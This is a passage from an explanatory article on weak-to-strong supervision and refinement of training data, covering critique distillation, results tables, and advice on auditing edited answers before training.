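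The method also worked with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and later up to a minute to choose between an existing answer and a model's. One worker had described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a kind of natural forest, and another chose the model's correct explanation. After two rounds, the model trained on the revised examples did better than the one trained with DPO in GPT-4o's evaluation. But these workers wrote unreliably because they were short of time, and they still seemed to judge answers fairly well, which people who don't understand the task may not do.

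### Why some of the old behaviour can survive

Refinement can preserve a strong model's ability but fail to change its behaviour completely. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the strong model reads some of the weak model's answers and then writes its own. The developer trains the strong model on these new answers.

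The researchers treat a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, from which it infers the one that fits each question. The weak model's examples make the desired way more likely, but rarely certain. If they raise its probability to 90%, about 10% of refined answers will still follow the old way, whether the developer generates 10,000 or 100,000. Within this mathematical model, the researchers prove that neither refinement nor direct training on weak answers reaches the target behaviour, however much data the developer collects.

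They also ran a small test in which GPT-4o mini had to adopt a particular persona, using examples from four much weaker models. Training directly on the weak answers lowered its accuracy. Training on refined answers preserved its accuracy, but the model adopted the persona only partly and kept some of the unwanted style. A third method did better on both accuracy and persona. It sorted the strong model's own answers into groups and trained the model only on the group most like the weak examples.

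The third method works only if the strong model's outputs that show the wanted behaviour already form a recognisable group. Outputs written in a particular persona probably do, but correct mathematical reasoning may not, and Somerstep and colleagues doubt that the method is practical for such tasks.

The loss of accuracy from training on weak answers seems to conflict with the results of Burns and colleagues, where strong models outperformed their weak supervisors. The models' starting points probably explain the difference. Burns and colleagues used models that had not yet learned to perform the tasks, so even flawed labels taught them something. GPT-4o mini was already a capable assistant, so it had more accuracy to lose by imitating worse answers. Correcting a good generator's outputs is closer to the GPT-4o mini case.

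*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) describes another way to pass on a behaviour without the weak model's other habits. The method compares a weak model before and after alignment training and generates examples with words that the training made more likely. Habits common to both versions should partly cancel out. Students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on examples from 3-billion-parameter models, scored about 16.5% higher on average than before this training. The tests measured preferences between chatbot answers, so they don't show whether the students' answers became more accurate.

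### Teaching a model to do without its critic

When a strong model revises an answer using a weak model's critique, a bad critique can make the answer worse, but the developer can also turn good critiques into training data. Jin and colleagues call their method on-policy critique distillation. The model learns from its own current answers ("on-policy") by imitating another model ("distillation"), which in this case is the same model with access to the critique.

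1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
4. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
5. For each critique it keeps, the system goes through the original answer word by word. At each point, it calculates which next words the strong model would favour if it could read the critique. Training pushes the model towards the same preferences without the critique.
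6. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose an answer must be under 100 words and the critique is that it is too long. With the critique in its context, the model is more likely to end the answer sooner, and training makes this more likely even without the critique. The revised answer is used only to test the critique, and the model never trains directly on its text.

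The researchers trained Phi-4 to follow instructions, with the smaller Phi-4-mini as critic, and tested it on IFEval. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 129 graduate-level science questions and tested it on 121 others. The model answered each test question eight times. The "best" column gives the highest score at any point in training.

| Test and measure | Before training | Best | At the end |
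|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, average accuracy | 61.60% | 68.74% | 68.69% |
| Instructions, at least one of eight right | 75.97% | 80.41% | 78.19% |
| Science, average accuracy | 38.22% | 42.67% | 39.26% |
| Science, at least one of eight right | 70.25% | 76.86% | 76.86% |

The gain in following instructions lasted to the end of training. The science result is much weaker. Average accuracy ended only one point above its starting level, and the best scores on the two measures came from different stages. The jump in the last row is eight more questions solved, and the round before it showed no gain. Choosing the best stage by its test score also exaggerates the benefit, because some of the variation is chance.

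The filter is a bigger problem for the claim that weak supervision is enough. The developer needs an answer key or a reliable automatic check to decide whether a revised answer is correct. Even if the critic is weak, the developer relies on a strong signal to choose which of its critiques to use. A developer who had the correct answers could also train the strong model on its own correct attempts, without a critic. Jin and colleagues don't report that comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the critiques add to the answer key.

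A critique of an answer that was already right also passes the correctness test, as long as the revision stays right. The relevance test may remove some of these critiques, but passing both tests doesn't prove that a critique caused an improvement.

If no answer key exists, a model would have to judge the revisions. Suppose 40% of revisions are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Only 64% of the critiques that pass would have led to a right answer. The accepted wrong revisions would also tend to be of the kinds the judge overrates, so the student could learn those mistakes as a pattern. The method is therefore better suited to tasks such as code with good tests or instructions that a program can check, and it remains unproven for tasks that nobody can reliably mark.

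### Checks before training on edits

The developer should keep every original answer alongside its edited version, with a record of the corrector, its settings and any critique it used. If a problem appears later, the developer can restore the affected answers without discarding the whole set. The developer can also correct the originals again with a better model, instead of adding another round of edits to text that has already drifted from the original.

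The most useful experiment is to train two copies of the same model, one on the original outputs and one on the edited ones, with the same questions and the same amount of training. The copy trained on the original outputs is the do-nothing baseline. A third copy, trained only on outputs that the corrector left unchanged, can show whether the edits themselves help. If it does as well as the copy trained on edits, the corrector may be useful only for finding bad examples, which the developer can drop instead of rewriting. The third set will be smaller and may contain easier questions, so the developer should match the other sets to it in size and difficulty. Trials on small models take less compute, but a large model may learn different habits from the same data, so a promising result needs at least one test on a model closer to full size.

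An audit should sort edits by type as well as count the harmful ones. Suppose reviewers check 500 edits and find that 25 (5%) are harmful. If 30 of the 500 delete a safety warning and 20 of those deletions are harmful, the harm rate is two-thirds for the deletions and about 1% for the other 470 edits. Restoring all the deleted warnings would undo 20 harmful edits and ten good ones, and would remove the pattern that a new model is most likely to learn.

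The types of change to check depend on the data, but changes to numbers, names, negations, warnings, refusals and expressions of doubt are a reasonable start. Rare types may need extra sampling, since a random sample of 500 could contain only one or two examples. Toral's measures can help detect gradual changes in style that reviewers don't see in individual edits. Vocabulary variety falls as a text gets longer, so the original and edited samples should contain the same number of words.

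After training, the developer should test the new model on questions related to each common type of edit, including questions not in the training set. If the model now omits warnings on topics where the corrector made no edits, it has learned the corrector's habit of removing them. If the same corrector edits the model's outputs to produce the next training set, the habit can grow with each generation, much as repeated passes can damage a single answer. The developer is more likely to notice this with new human-written examples and a judge unrelated to the corrector.
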